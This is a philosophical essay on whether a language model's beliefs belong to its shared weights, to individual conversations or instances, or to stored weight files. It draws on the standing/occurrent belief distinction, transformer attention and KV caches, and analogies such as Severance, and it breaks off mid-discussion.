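# Dividing belief-like states between a language model's weights and its individual conversations

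## Standing and occurrent beliefs, and what a language model stores and computes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, and the training fixes billions of numbers, called weights, that then determine how the program responds to text. All users share one set of weights, and a popular model takes part in a great many separate conversations at once. Users commonly say that the thing they are talking to knows or believes something, but it is unclear whether they are describing the model that all the conversations share, a computer that runs it, or something that exists only within one conversation. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the individuation question: if a language model forms states that resemble mental ones, what entity do those states belong to?

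We can ask how to divide beliefs between a language model's weights and its individual conversations without granting that the model has a mind. Beckmann and Butlin observe that a person who regards talk of a model's beliefs as a useful fiction still has to decide which entity the fiction is about. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives the similar example of a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees whether or not it believes anything in the ordinary sense. "Belief" can be read in that undemanding sense throughout.

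Suppose two colleagues use the same model, with no memory feature linking their accounts. In conversation A, the first user writes that the budget meeting has moved to Thursday. In conversation B, the second user mistakenly writes that the same meeting has moved to Tuesday. When the users later ask for a reminder of the day, the model answers "Thursday" in A and "Tuesday" in B. When they ask for the capital of France, it answers "Paris" in both, as it does in every other conversation.

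What has each of these beliefs? If a single thing takes part in both conversations, it believes both that the meeting is on Thursday and that it is on Tuesday, and it cannot notice the contradiction because nothing typed in A reaches B. If there are two things, neither contradicts itself, and they are like two people who heard different news. But then it is unclear whether they share one belief about Paris or have one each, like strangers who both learned it at school. It is also unclear whether anything still has that belief after both conversations end.

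### Standing beliefs, occurrent beliefs and dispositions to believe

Philosophers usually treat belief as an attitude that someone takes to a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the individual who has the attitude, A is the attitude and P expresses the proposition. In the case of the two conversations, the only difficulty is identifying S. What S can be depends partly on the kind of belief, because something that could hold a belief for years might not be the sort of thing that could make a judgment right now.

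In Chalmers's example, a sleeper still believes that Paris is the capital of France. This is a standing belief (many writers say "dispositional belief"), which a person holds even when not using it. Someone who is actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia has an occurrent belief, one that is active at a particular time. H. H. Price pointed out in his Gifford lecture *The Dispositional Analysis* that without standing beliefs, we would lose most of what we believe every time we fell asleep.

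When we attribute a standing belief to someone, we are saying what would happen in certain circumstances, much as "salt dissolves in water" is true of salt in a dry jar. Price spelled such claims out as a series of conditionals, each stating what event would occur in particular circumstances. The conditionals can fail for incidental reasons. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, discuss Kate, who has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death but panics in the exam. She writes "1603", which is right, but feels that she is guessing. They hold that Kate believed it all along and that the panic masked her belief, as packaging masks the fragility of a glass. Something similar can happen with a language model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that a superficial change in a task's wording can make a model's performance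 collapse, and that a failure may not indicate a lack of the underlying competence. So one wrong answer about Paris would not be enough to show that the model lacked the belief.

Rose and Schaffer define an occurrent belief as a thought that someone consciously endorses. Under that definition, we would have to settle whether a language model is conscious before we could say whether it has any occurrent beliefs. Chalmers requires only that the state be active, and we can at least begin to investigate that by examining the model's computation.

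Some philosophers deny that there are occurrent beliefs in either sense. On the dispositional analysis that Price describes, a belief is something a person has for a period, like a taste for oysters. Thinking of the meeting and mentally assenting to "it's on Thursday" would manifest the belief but would not itself be a belief, just as eating a plate of oysters is not itself a taste for them. On this view, "occurrent belief" is a misleading name for something else. Chalmers also thinks "judgment" is perhaps the better word.

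A standing belief need not last long. Price gives the example of someone who gets up believing that today is Thursday and stops believing it on seeing the newspaper at breakfast. Similarly, once the user in conversation A has announced the new date and the conversation has moved on to who will bring the slides, whatever believes that the meeting is on Thursday has a standing belief, even if it lasts only half an hour.

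Robert Audi (1994) also distinguished having a standing belief from having a disposition to believe. Someone with only the disposition does not yet hold the belief but is ready to form it when the question comes up. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, illustrates this with the number 112. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, so somebody who knows the rule can quickly work out that 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and hence that 112 is not divisible by 3. Before doing the sum, most people don't believe this but are disposed to. Audi's own test, quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the essay collection *Rational Belief*, is whether a person retrieves the proposition from memory, as with a standing belief, or has "accessibility only through a belief formation process", as with a disposition to believe. Audi also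 distinguishes the disposition from a bare capacity to be persuaded of something. For a disposition to believe, the causal basis for the belief must already be in place, so that the person need only think of the proposition to believe it.

Philosophers disagree about where the border runs between dispositional beliefs and mere dispositions to believe. A person who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, and nobody supposes that the brain stores a separate record of each. Rose and Schaffer accept that a normal human being may well have infinitely many dispositional beliefs, including beliefs in basic arithmetical truths that the person has never considered. Audi would classify most such cases as dispositions to believe, which keeps the number of beliefs manageable. The border is especially hard to find in a language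 model from the outside. A current model will say straight away that Paris is the capital of France and that 112 is not divisible by 3, but the two answers alone do not reveal whether the model looked something up or worked something out. Telling which it did requires knowing what happens between the question and the answer.

### How a model produces an answer

When the user in conversation A asks what day the meeting is on, the context is the whole conversation so far, which consists of the user's messages, any instructions from the developer or the service, and the model's own earlier replies. Software first splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers).

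Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron combines and enriches the information at the position itself. The weights are the numbers that govern these operations, and they are the same for every token. The vectors that the model computes along the way are activations. At the top of the stack, the model turns the last vector into a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. Millière and Buckner write this as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

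One trip through the stack of layers is called a forward pass. The program picks a token according to the resulting probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs another pass to get the next one. A reply of two hundred tokens therefore takes about two hundred passes, each with a slightly longer context than the last.

Attention is the part that lets "Thursday", typed twenty messages ago, affect the answer now. Beckmann and Butlin describe how it works. When the model processes a token, each attention head (one of many small units that do this job in parallel within a layer) computes two vectors for it. The key works as an index entry, marking what kind of information is present at that position. The value carries the information. The program saves both in a store called the KV cache. At a later token the head computes a third vector, the query, and compares it with all the saved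 keys. It then adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aᵢvᵢ

Here each v is a value vector, and the a's are positive numbers that sum to 1 and are largest for the positions whose keys best fit the query. The head feeds the result into the vector for the current token, which the rest of the network then processes.

Their worked example is the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". One attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the perceptron layers combine the two names and retrieve a fact stored in the weights, that this person plays basketball. Another head carries this fact to the last position, where it makes "basketball" the likely next word. The model presumably produces "Paris" in a similar way, using the link between France and its capital stored in the weights. It cannot produce "Thursday" that way, because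 training ended before anyone moved the meeting and the weights contain nothing about it. The model has to get the date from the keys and values it computed from the user's message.

Only some of these things change as the conversation goes on.

| | In the course of conversation A | Across conversations A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay the same | The same in both |
| Context | Grows with every token that the user or the model adds | Different |
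| Activations | New for every token; the program discards most of them after the pass | Different |
| KV cache | Gains keys and values in every layer for each new token | Different |

The KV cache is a part of the activations that the program keeps. When a conversation moves to another server, the usual practice is to leave the old cache behind and rebuild it by running the transcript through the same weights again, which engineers call pre-filling. Beckmann and Butlin report that the rebuilt cache is extremely similar to the original, with only tiny rounding differences.

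Researchers disagree about how much this machinery connects one moment of a conversation to the next. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that successive forward passes share only the transcript and the weights, and that this connection is too thin for any lasting conversational partner. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the passes are linked much more extensively. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions, or 64,000 separate links, each carrying a vector of 128 numbers. They add that some of what passes along these links looks like belief or intention. Their reply is a strong objection to the idea that each pass starts with nothing but text. Still, the same weights can regenerate the cache from the transcript, so the cache contains hardly any information that the transcript and weights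 don't jointly determine. It stores that information already processed into a form the next pass can use.

### Vehicles and bearers

The vehicle of a belief is the physical or computational state that encodes it, and the bearer is the entity that has the belief, the S in "S believes that P". We already distinguish the two in people. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, encode what a person learned about Paris, but the person is the one who believes it. When Rose and Schaffer argue that a memory trace was guiding Kate's hand in the exam, the trace is the vehicle, and Kate is the bearer of the belief that Elizabeth died in 1603. Saying that a language model's weights believe that Paris is the capital of France, or that its KV cache believes that the meeting is on Thursday, confuses the vehicle with the bearer.

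Chalmers writes that in a neural network the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations would encode occurrent ones. This is a claim about what encodes the attitudes, and by itself it doesn't settle whether both kinds belong to the same subject. Similarly, a person's memories and current thoughts depend on different brain states, but that doesn't show that two people are present.

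The two questions are still connected. A representationalist thinks that having a belief requires an internal representation that plays the right role, and so will want the bearer to include the vehicle or at least use it. That rules out conversation B as a bearer of the Thursday belief, because no computation in B has access to the message in A. It does much less to settle who believes that Paris is the capital of France, because both conversations use the same weights. An interpretivist ascribes beliefs based on behaviour, and so can look for the bearer without first finding a vehicle.

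### What the bearer might be

The candidates differ in how they divide up the two conversations.

- The model is the function that an architecture and a set of weights define together. A and B use the same function, so on this view there is one bearer for both.
- A weight file is a copy of the weights that nobody is running, for instance on a disk in a data centre. There may be many such files for one model, and they would still exist if every conversation stopped.
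- A hardware instance is a particular piece of equipment running the model over some period. One processor can handle A and B side by side. Conversely, A may be spread over several machines, with one step taking place in New York and the next in Texas.
- An instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware does the work. The literature often says "virtual instance". A and B are two instances, even if they share a processor.
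- A thread is a series of instances that take over one conversational history from each other. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a view of this kind, on which users talk to virtual entities that are bound to a conversation's memory.
- A persona is a stable, recognisable profile of apparent beliefs, values and traits that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant that developers train it to be. The same persona can turn up in A and in B, and recent work on how models encode such characters has made it a serious candidate.

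Instances and threads differ only when the model changes partway through a conversation, as when a service passes a hard question from its standard model to a slower reasoning model. If this happens in A, the new model cannot use the old KV cache, because keys and values can be used only with the weights that computed them. It has to process the transcript afresh. It will pick up "Thursday", which is in the transcript, but anything the first model had worked out and not yet put into words may be lost. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with a rhyming couplet. Given a first line that ends in "grab it", Anthropic's model Claude had activated a representation of "rabbit" before it wrote a word of the second line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it might well end the line with a different rhyme. They conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other, if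 it contains any. Chalmers counts only one, because he wants the user's conversational partner to last as long as the conversation does.

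## The proposal that the model has the standing beliefs and the conversation the occurrent ones

Conversations A and B use the same weights but compute different activations, and they agree about Paris but not about the meeting. It is tempting to line these facts up. On the resulting proposal, the model is what believes that Paris is the capital of France, and each conversation has its own active judgments about whatever comes up in it. Nothing then contradicts itself, because the model has no opinion about the meeting and the two conversations judge it separately. (Strictly, the judge would be the instance, since an exchange of text doesn't believe anything. "Conversation" is a convenient shorthand.)

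We can write the proposal as an argument:

1. Weights encode standing beliefs.
2. Activations encode occurrent beliefs.
3. The weights belong to the model, and each set of activations belongs to one conversation.
4. So standing beliefs belong to the model, and occurrent beliefs belong to conversations.

Chalmers made the claims in steps 1 and 2 in January 2025. Both appear in brackets while he is explaining what a propositional attitude is, and he doesn't argue for either. Goldstein and Levinstein had already drawn the same mapping in a footnote to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024).

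Some experimental evidence supports both steps. Chalmers describes work by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They found a middle layer that mattered especially for this answer and retrained it so that the model tended to answer "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. Because the researchers had changed the weights rather than a particular context, every later conversation with that model would start from the changed answer. The change was patchy, though, since the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". So the experiment shows that weights control a disposition to answer, which is weaker than showing that they hold a record of the proposition.

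For activations, Chalmers cites Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play the board game Othello and could then read from its activations which tiles were on which squares. When they changed the activations for a black tile on square e4 to those for a white one, the network chose moves as if the tile were white. Another game running on the same weights would have had different activations, much as A and B do.

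### From the vehicle to the bearer

Even if both steps are true, the conclusion doesn't follow yet. Steps 1 and 2 are about vehicles, and the conclusion is about bearers. The argument needs a further premise to connect them:

- **Bridge premise.** If a vehicle belongs to something, then so does the belief that the vehicle encodes.

"Belongs to" is vague, and on its most natural readings the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. If it means "is part of", the belief about Paris belongs to the model, but it also belongs to conversation A, because the instance in A is the model at work, weights included. If it means "is used by", A again has the belief, because it uses the weights for every token. The premise sounds like a truism because it is hard to imagine how it could fail in a person.

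The conclusion follows only if "belongs to" means something like "is peculiar to". On this reading, if many conversations share a vehicle, the belief belongs to what they have in common and not to each conversation.

The best reason for reading it this way is probably that we then count fewer beliefs. The weights link France to Paris once, and it seems excessive to count a million beliefs because a million conversations are open. But ordinary human cases don't help us decide whether sharing matters, since no two people share their synapses. Suppose twins joined at the head shared the brain tissue that stores what they know of geography. Each twin can immediately say what the capital of France is, and each relies on that knowledge when she plans a trip. I expect most people would say that each twin believes that Paris is the capital, and few would say that only the pair does. If that's right,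 several subjects can each have a belief that is stored only once.

The division also makes it hard to say what happens when a belief becomes active. When the user in A asks for the capital of France, a standing belief presumably becomes a judgment. If the model has the belief and the conversation makes the judgment, then one thing's belief has become another thing's judgment. This is a little like a clerk at an insurance company applying the company's policy of refusing claims on old roofs to a particular roof. But the clerk has to know the policy to apply it, and so has a standing belief too.

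Reasoning raises the same problem. Suppose the Thursday meeting is in the capital of France, and the user in A asks for help with travel. The model suggests a hotel in Paris for Wednesday night. That suggestion depends on the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which comes from the weights, and the belief that the meeting is on Thursday, which comes from the context. If these standing beliefs have different bearers, nothing believes both premises of the inference.

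### Who defends it

No philosopher seems to have defended the full conclusion in print. Chalmers's remarks about weights and activations concern only the vehicles of belief, and when he later asks what users are talking to, he doesn't split the beliefs between two bearers. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes his definition, on which a system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that p, whether or not it really believes anything. Chalmers attributes such states to the thread, which lasts as long as the conversation.

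Goldstein and Levinstein attribute both kinds of state to "LLMs" without separating the model from its conversations. In a footnote, they respond to an argument they draw from the philosopher Grace Helton. Helton holds that you believe something only if you ought to give it up in the face of strong counter-evidence, and that you ought to do only what you can. Because a model's weights stay fixed after training, it might seem that the model can't revise anything and so has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation. They allow that, if Helton is right, language models might have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional, or standing, ones. The weights would then hold unchanging representations that guide inference but aren't beliefs. A defender of the divided proposal could then still attribute occurrent beliefs to conversations, but could no longer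 attribute standing beliefs to the model.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, come closest to a divided view. They ask whether beliefs go with the model or with the instance, and expect the answer to be "somewhere in between". Training gives instances of one model much of the same knowledge, while different evidence and different chains of reasoning lead their beliefs to differ. This is a claim about how similar the instances' beliefs are, and it doesn't require the model to be a further believer, just as siblings can have similar beliefs because they grew up in one house without the house or the family being a believer too.

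### Four cases

The proposal combines two distinctions: whether information comes from training or from the context, and whether it is active. Together they give four cases.

| | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| From the weights | The capital of France, while the conversation is about slides | The capital of France, when the user asks for it |
| From the context | The user's name, given at turn 3 and not yet needed | The user's name, when the model uses it at turn 40 |

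While conversation A is about slides, the weights still link France to Paris, so the proposal attributes the standing belief to the model. When the user asks, activations in A encode the answer, and the proposal attributes the judgment to A. A defender would want both results.

In Beckmann and Butlin's basketball example, the model retrieves a fact from its weights at the word "Jordan", and attention then carries it to later positions. The keys and values computed along the way stay in the conversation's cache after the question has passed, so a fact that came from training can leave a trace there that later replies can draw on. A defender of the proposal has to decide whether the conversation has now acquired a standing belief that the model already had.

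Facts that a user supplies during a conversation are harder for the proposal to classify. A user might write at turn 3 that her name is Priya, discuss tax law for an hour, and ask at turn 40 for a letter, which the model signs "Priya". The proposal handles turn 40 easily, since by then activations encode the name. Turn 20 is harder. If she had asked for her name then, the model would have given it, and we rely on the same kind of conditional when we say that a sleeper believes that Paris is the capital of France. Yet no weight encodes her name, because training ended before she typed it.

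The name is also not active in any ordinary sense. In Llama 3 70B, a one-token name leaves 640 pairs of keys and values in the cache, one for each of 8 heads in each of 80 layers. The model compares later queries with these keys, but a sentence about tax law may use little of the stored information. While Priya is at lunch, the model may do no computation for the conversation, and the service may delete the cache and keep only the transcript.

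One response is to count the cache as activations and call the belief occurrent. Goldstein and Levinstein seem inclined toward this view in a footnote, where they describe learning within a conversation as a change in occurrent representations. But "occurrent" would then no longer mean active, since it would cover a name that has played no part in the conversation for an hour.

Another response is to deny that anything at turn 20 believes her name is Priya. On this view, there is only a disposition to believe it, which produces a belief when the model consults turn 3 again. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives this some support. It led nine models to the same prediction in different ways, such as by giving them a list of observations or a summary of them, and then examined how new evidence changed the prediction. A prediction based on 64 observations should be harder to change than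 one based on 8. But models with 8 to 12 billion parameters treated a summary as worth a few dozen observations, regardless of the number it stated. The paper concludes that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out the strength of that evidence each time from the text they reread.

So how firmly a model holds something it learned from the context may not be a state it carries from turn to turn. But a name differs in kind from an estimate, and the finding is compatible with the model holding the answer itself. The denial may also rule out too much, because the model has to do some computation to get "Paris" out of its weights as well. Audi's test asks whether a person retrieves a proposition from memory or forms the belief afresh. By that test, matching a query to a key saved at turn 3 looks at least as much like retrieval as getting "Paris" from the weights does.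 It looks less like retrieval if the service has deleted the cache and has to run the whole transcript through the model again.

The remaining response is to concede the case and say that the conversation has standing beliefs about what it learned from the context, the model has standing beliefs from training, and the conversation makes all the judgments. This covers all four cases, but it divides standing beliefs by where the information came from and gives the conversation both standing and occurrent beliefs. It is not obvious why a conversation could have a standing belief about Priya's name but not about Paris.

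### One bearer for both kinds of belief

The main rival view attributes both the standing beliefs and the occurrent ones to the instance. On this view, the weights play the role for the instance that synapses play for a person, who has both the standing belief about Paris and the occurrent judgment that a question prompts. Congdon finds it obvious that users are talking to a combination of the weights, the context and the procedure that runs the weights on the context, which would make the weights part of the conversational partner.

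Simon Goldstein defends a view of this kind in a comment on the blog pauldfr. He thinks that much talk of personas comes from a misguided search for a single set of beliefs and desires to attribute to an overall model. He proposes assigning them instead to individual agents, "roughly individuated by the conversation". He and Levinstein had earlier raised the idea in response to the worry that language models are too sensitive to their prompts to have stable beliefs. They suggest that if GPT-4 writes poetry for you one day and plays chess with you the next, you have in effect dealt with two agents, and the one playing chess has no interest in poetry.

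They also offer a different answer, that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the conversations, and that what the model says sometimes differs from what it believes. Both kinds of belief would again belong to one bearer, but that bearer would be the model. This answer doesn't fit the meeting case well, because nothing from A reaches B, so the model's answer in B can't be concealing what it learned in A.

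Attributing both kinds of belief to the instance resolves the cases that were problems for the division. The instance believes both that Paris is the capital and that the meeting is on Thursday, so it can work out where the user needs a hotel. It can believe at turn 20 that the user is called Priya. When a belief becomes active, the instance that already had it makes the judgment.

The comparison with synapses is weak in one respect, because a person's synapses serve only that person, while many conversations share the same weights. On the rival view, a million open conversations would involve a million beliefs about Paris, yet an engineer could change them all with one edit, which nobody could do with the beliefs of a million people. Each instance would also start with a huge stock of beliefs that it never acquired, and lose them when the conversation ended. On the divided proposal, those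 beliefs have a longer history, although it is a separate question whether a weight file believes anything while nothing is running it. I don't think the sharing refutes the rival view, given the case of the twins. The shared weights explain why the instances agree, even in their mistakes, and they can do so without being a believer or part of any believer beyond the instances.

Variation in a model's answers doesn't by itself favour either the division or its rival. Chalmers suggests that when a verdict depends on the prompt, the system makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief, though it may have something like a belief relative to a context. Congdon goes further and thinks that only a few preferences, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, persist across a model's conversations. An instruction to play a villain can invert the apparent beliefs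 at once. A defender of the division could attribute to the model only the beliefs that survive most changes of context, and attribute the rest to conversations. A defender of the rival view could instead say that nearly all instances share some beliefs and only a few instances have the others.

### The divided workers of *Severance*

Chalmers draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which employees undergo a procedure that separates their memories of work from those of the rest of their lives. At work, an employee's "innie" remembers nothing from outside, and at home the "outie" remembers nothing from work. In the first episode, a new innie wakes on a conference table and can't recall her name or home state, but she easily understands the questions she is asked. Innie and outie therefore share a language and much general knowledge but not the memories of their days, and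 conversations A and B are in a similar position.

Mark works at Lumon, where his innie's best friend is a colleague called Petey. When Petey approaches Mark's outie in a diner, the outie doesn't recognise him. The innie plainly has standing beliefs of his own. He doesn't stop believing that Petey is his friend whenever he thinks about something else, just as the name from turn 3 doesn't seem to vanish at turn 20. The original proposal leaves a conversation only its occurrent beliefs, so it has no good counterpart to the innie's standing beliefs.

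General knowledge is the better test of the amended proposal. If someone asked Mark's innie for the capital of France, we would naturally credit him with the belief as well as the answer. It would be strange to say that he judges that it is Paris but that the standing belief belongs only to something he shares with his outie, so the example favours the rival. Someone who thinks there is only one Mark, with badly partitioned memories, will count differently but still give both kinds of belief to one bearer. According to Congdon, Chalmers compares the choice between one Mark and two to the dispute over whether personal identity depends on the body or on psychological links such as memory, and sympathises with the psychological view.

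Two differences from Mark's case slightly support the division. Mark's shared knowledge and his private memories are both in one brain, while a language model keeps what all its conversations share in the weights and what one conversation has learned in its context and cache, so the two are easier to separate in the model. Innie and outie also take turns, whereas A and B can run at the same time, which makes them harder to see as phases of a single life.

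### Endlessly many standing beliefs

Another objection to the model's side of the division concerns how much the model would believe. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism as the view that believing something is having suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. It quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe that P is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if P and your other beliefs were true. Believing P in this sense doesn't require a separate record of P.

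Chalmers points out that a system that believes p arguably has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q. A model that believes that Paris is the capital of France would then also believe that either Paris is the capital of France or the budget meeting is on Thursday, although the model was supposed to have no opinions about the meeting. No set of weights could store infinitely many such beliefs separately, so step 1 of the argument is true only if "encode" covers whatever the model could work out from what it stores.

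Chalmers raises the point because he wants a "thought log", a running list of an AI system's attitudes, and an infinite list would be useless. He suggests listing only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones. A more direct reply is that the definition omits the computation needed to activate a belief. It could require that a system get from the question to the judgment in at most c units of computation, and otherwise the system would not have the standing belief.

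The amount of work matters because networks with the same dispositions can differ inside. Suppose one network has a stored link for p and derives "p or q" from it using general logic, while another has a separate stored link for "p or q". Both output "yes" when asked whether p or q. If an engineer then removes the link for p, the first network may lose its basis for that answer, while the second can still produce it. A list of beliefs that treats the two networks alike will omit this difference.

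The difficulty is choosing c. Even one forward pass, a seemingly natural limit for a language model, would admit a great many trivial beliefs, because a capable model can do a lot in one pass. Under that limit, a model that answers immediately that 112 is not divisible by 3 would already believe it, while one that first has to write out the sum of the digits would only be disposed to believe it. We can also reasonably ask what talk of standing beliefs adds once we know which links a network stores and which answers it computes. Chalmers's general answer to such doubts is that explanations in terms of attitudes can give reasons and capture generalisations that a purely algorithmic account misses, even if the algorithmic account predicts better.

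The work needed to retrieve a belief also bears on whether the model or the conversation has it, because that work depends on the context. In Priya's conversation, her name and the capital of France are both easy to retrieve. In someone else's conversation, the capital is just as easy to retrieve, but no amount of work would recover her name. By this measure, there is as much reason to attribute a standing belief about Paris to Priya's conversation as one about her name. There is still some reason to attribute the belief about Paris to the model, since it is easy to retrieve in any conversation, but the retrieval always takes place in a particular conversation.

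## Whether stored weights can have occurrent states, or any beliefs

Suppose everyone stops using the model from conversations A and B. The company shuts down its servers and keeps one copy of the weights on a disk in a cupboard. Presumably nothing in the cupboard is judging that Paris is the capital of France. The argument for this is short:

1. Something has an occurrent state at a given time only if it is active in the relevant way at that time.
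2. A stored weight file is not active in that way.
3. So a stored weight file has no occurrent states.

The first premise only spells out what "occurrent" means. The second needs the words "in that way" because a stored file undergoes other kinds of activity. A backup program might copy it every night, and another might add up its numbers to check for damage. Both read the numbers that link France to Paris, but they would treat a file of holiday photos the same way. The link plays a part in a judgment only when a computer runs text through the network's layers, and nobody is doing that with the file in the cupboard. With the words "in that way" included, the argument seems sound. Even someone who accepts the dispositional analysis Price described, and so denies that there are occurrent beliefs, can agree with the conclusion.

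Even if a weight file has no occurrent states, the model might, because people also use "the model" to mean things other than the weight file.

### Three things called "the model"

The word "weights" can also mean the function that the weights define, or the weights in use, which are the copy in the memory of a computer that is running the network or ready to run it. In a tax office, the function corresponds to the tax schedule, a rule that assigns an amount of tax to each income. The stored weights correspond to a leaflet in a drawer that sets out the rule, and the weights in use correspond to another copy of the leaflet that a clerk works from at the counter.

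| | Has a place and a date | Takes part in computing answers | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function | No | No, though computers compute it | No, since a function with different outputs is a different function |
| A weight file | Yes | No | Yes, if someone overwrites it |
| The weights in use | Yes | Yes, whenever a conversation is running | Yes, but services normally keep them fixed |

The function has no occurrent states either. Nothing happens to the squaring function when a child works out that 7 squared is 49. But during a conversation, a processor multiplies vectors by the weights for every token, so the second premise of the argument is false of the weights then.

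When the user in A asks for the capital of France, A's instance is active. Whether this makes the model active too depends on how the two are related. A person taps a table when their finger does, because the finger is part of the person. If "the model" means all the running copies taken together, A's instance is likewise part of the model, and what happens in A happens in the model. But then the model can simultaneously judge that the meeting is on Thursday and judge that it is on Tuesday. We could say that it makes one judgment in A and the other in B, as someone can have warm hands and cold feet. But a judgment that the model makes only in A, and can't combine with any it makes in B, is hard to distinguish from a judgment that A's instance makes.

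The hardware doesn't fully separate the two conversations. A processor that handles A and B together may fetch a layer's weights from memory once and multiply them by vectors from both, so the fetch is equally part of both conversations. But the multiplication gives separate results for each, and those results are what differ between Thursday and Tuesday.

If "the model" means the function, an instance is an example of the model, not a part of it, just as a particular tiger is an example of its species. We say that the tiger has stripes, meaning the species, but we don't say that the tiger is asleep because one in a zoo is asleep. Lasting features carry over easily from examples to kinds, and passing episodes mostly don't, although "Humans landed on the Moon in 1969" credits a species with something that two of its members did. This closely resembles the divided proposal, which gives lasting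 beliefs to the model and passing judgments to conversations. But the species has stripes only because individual tigers have them. If the model believes that Paris is the capital of France in the same sense, its instances must have that standing belief themselves, which is the rival view.

### Chalmers's objections and standing beliefs

Chalmers holds that users of language models don't talk to abstract models. Beckmann and Butlin list three of his reasons: a model is abstract and need not exist in the world, it doesn't change over a conversation as an instance does, and it behaves too differently in different contexts for any one character to fit it. The third reason is about interpreting behaviour, while the first two are about what sort of thing a model is. Those two are good reasons for denying that users talk to a model, because someone you talk to has to take in what you say and produce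 a reply, and an abstract function doesn't do either.

Something can have a standing belief without doing those things, or at least without doing them now. Someone who is asleep isn't taking anything in but still believes that Paris is the capital of France. So an objection that rules out the model as a conversational partner may not rule out its having standing beliefs, which are the only beliefs the divided proposal attributes to it.

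Abstractness is also a problem for standing beliefs. Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion weights. If each takes up 16 bits, there are 2 to the power of 1.12 trillion ways of setting them, and the functions they define all exist equally as mathematical objects. Some give "Paris" as the capital of France, others give "Lyon", and nobody has ever run most of them. If functions have standing beliefs, then practically every opinion that a network of this size could express already had a believer before anyone built a computer. Training would only have led a company to a function that already had the right opinions, rather than giving any function a belief. That seems a good reason to look for the bearer of the beliefs among things that exist at particular times, as the file and the weights in use both do.

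The fact that the weights don't change is a much weaker reason to deny that they hold beliefs. Someone's belief about Paris can stay the same throughout a conversation about slides and still be an ordinary standing belief. A believer doesn't need to be able to learn, either. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts, but he kept much of what he had learned earlier, and nobody concluded that he had stopped believing it. He could also keep new information in mind briefly if nothing distracted him, which is a little like a model with fixed weights and a context.

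One version of the objection is stronger, but it applies only to the function. If, as Helton holds, believers must be able to give up a belief when the evidence goes against it, the function can't be a believer, because it can't change at all. When researchers edited GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the edited network computed a different function. The file and the weights in use can both survive an edit. They don't change in response to what a user types, but further training on new text would change them, and Molaison arguably had less capacity for that kind of change.

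### A sleeper, a preserved brain and an encyclopedia

A stored weights file that nobody is running might still have standing beliefs, because it resembles a sleeping person in some ways. The link between France and Paris is intact but inactive, and it will affect the model's answers as usual if someone starts the model. Starting it might take a few minutes, but some people take longer than that to wake up fully.

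Stored weights differ from a sleeping person because they can't answer a question until someone runs them. A sleeper has a working brain and body, so a loud enough question about France will wake her and get an answer. A better comparison may be a dying person's brain, preserved with every synapse fixed in place so that doctors could one day repair the tissue and revive her. People who think that she still exists during the decades in storage, in a kind of very deep sleep, will probably say that she still believes Paris is the capital of France. Others will say that she is dead for now and that only the information survives. Both sides agree that the synapses still encode what she learned, so they disagree about whether the belief has a bearer, not about its vehicle.

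A weight file depends on things outside it even more than the brain does. A brain's wiring is a large part of the machine that runs it, but a weight file doesn't fully determine what the network will do. The file lists numbers and which part of the network each group of numbers belongs to. Separate software specifies the operations, such as what a layer does with its result before passing it on. If the software applied the same layers in reverse order, the network's output would be close to gibberish.

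An encyclopedia also contains the information that Paris is the capital of France, and nobody thinks that the book believes it. Part of the explanation must be that the book can't combine its entries to draw conclusions. A reader does that and ends up with the belief. The file can't draw conclusions either, but an instance does when the model runs, as when the assistant in A suggests a hotel in Paris. The processor gets all its information about France from the file, so the file contributes far more to the result than an encyclopedia contributes to a reader's thinking. Still, in both cases the thing that uses the information is the more natural believer.

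This holds even for people who think beliefs can be stored outside the brain. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes what he needs to remember. They argued that Otto believes the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for others. The belief is partly in the notebook, but Otto is the one who has it, and nobody suggests that the notebook would still believe it without him.

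### Dispositions that depend on the surroundings

Someone who thinks the file has beliefs can reply that it does have a suitable disposition, namely to produce "Paris" when the right software runs it on the right hardware. Whether the file has that disposition while it is stored and not running depends on how a general dispute about dispositions is resolved.

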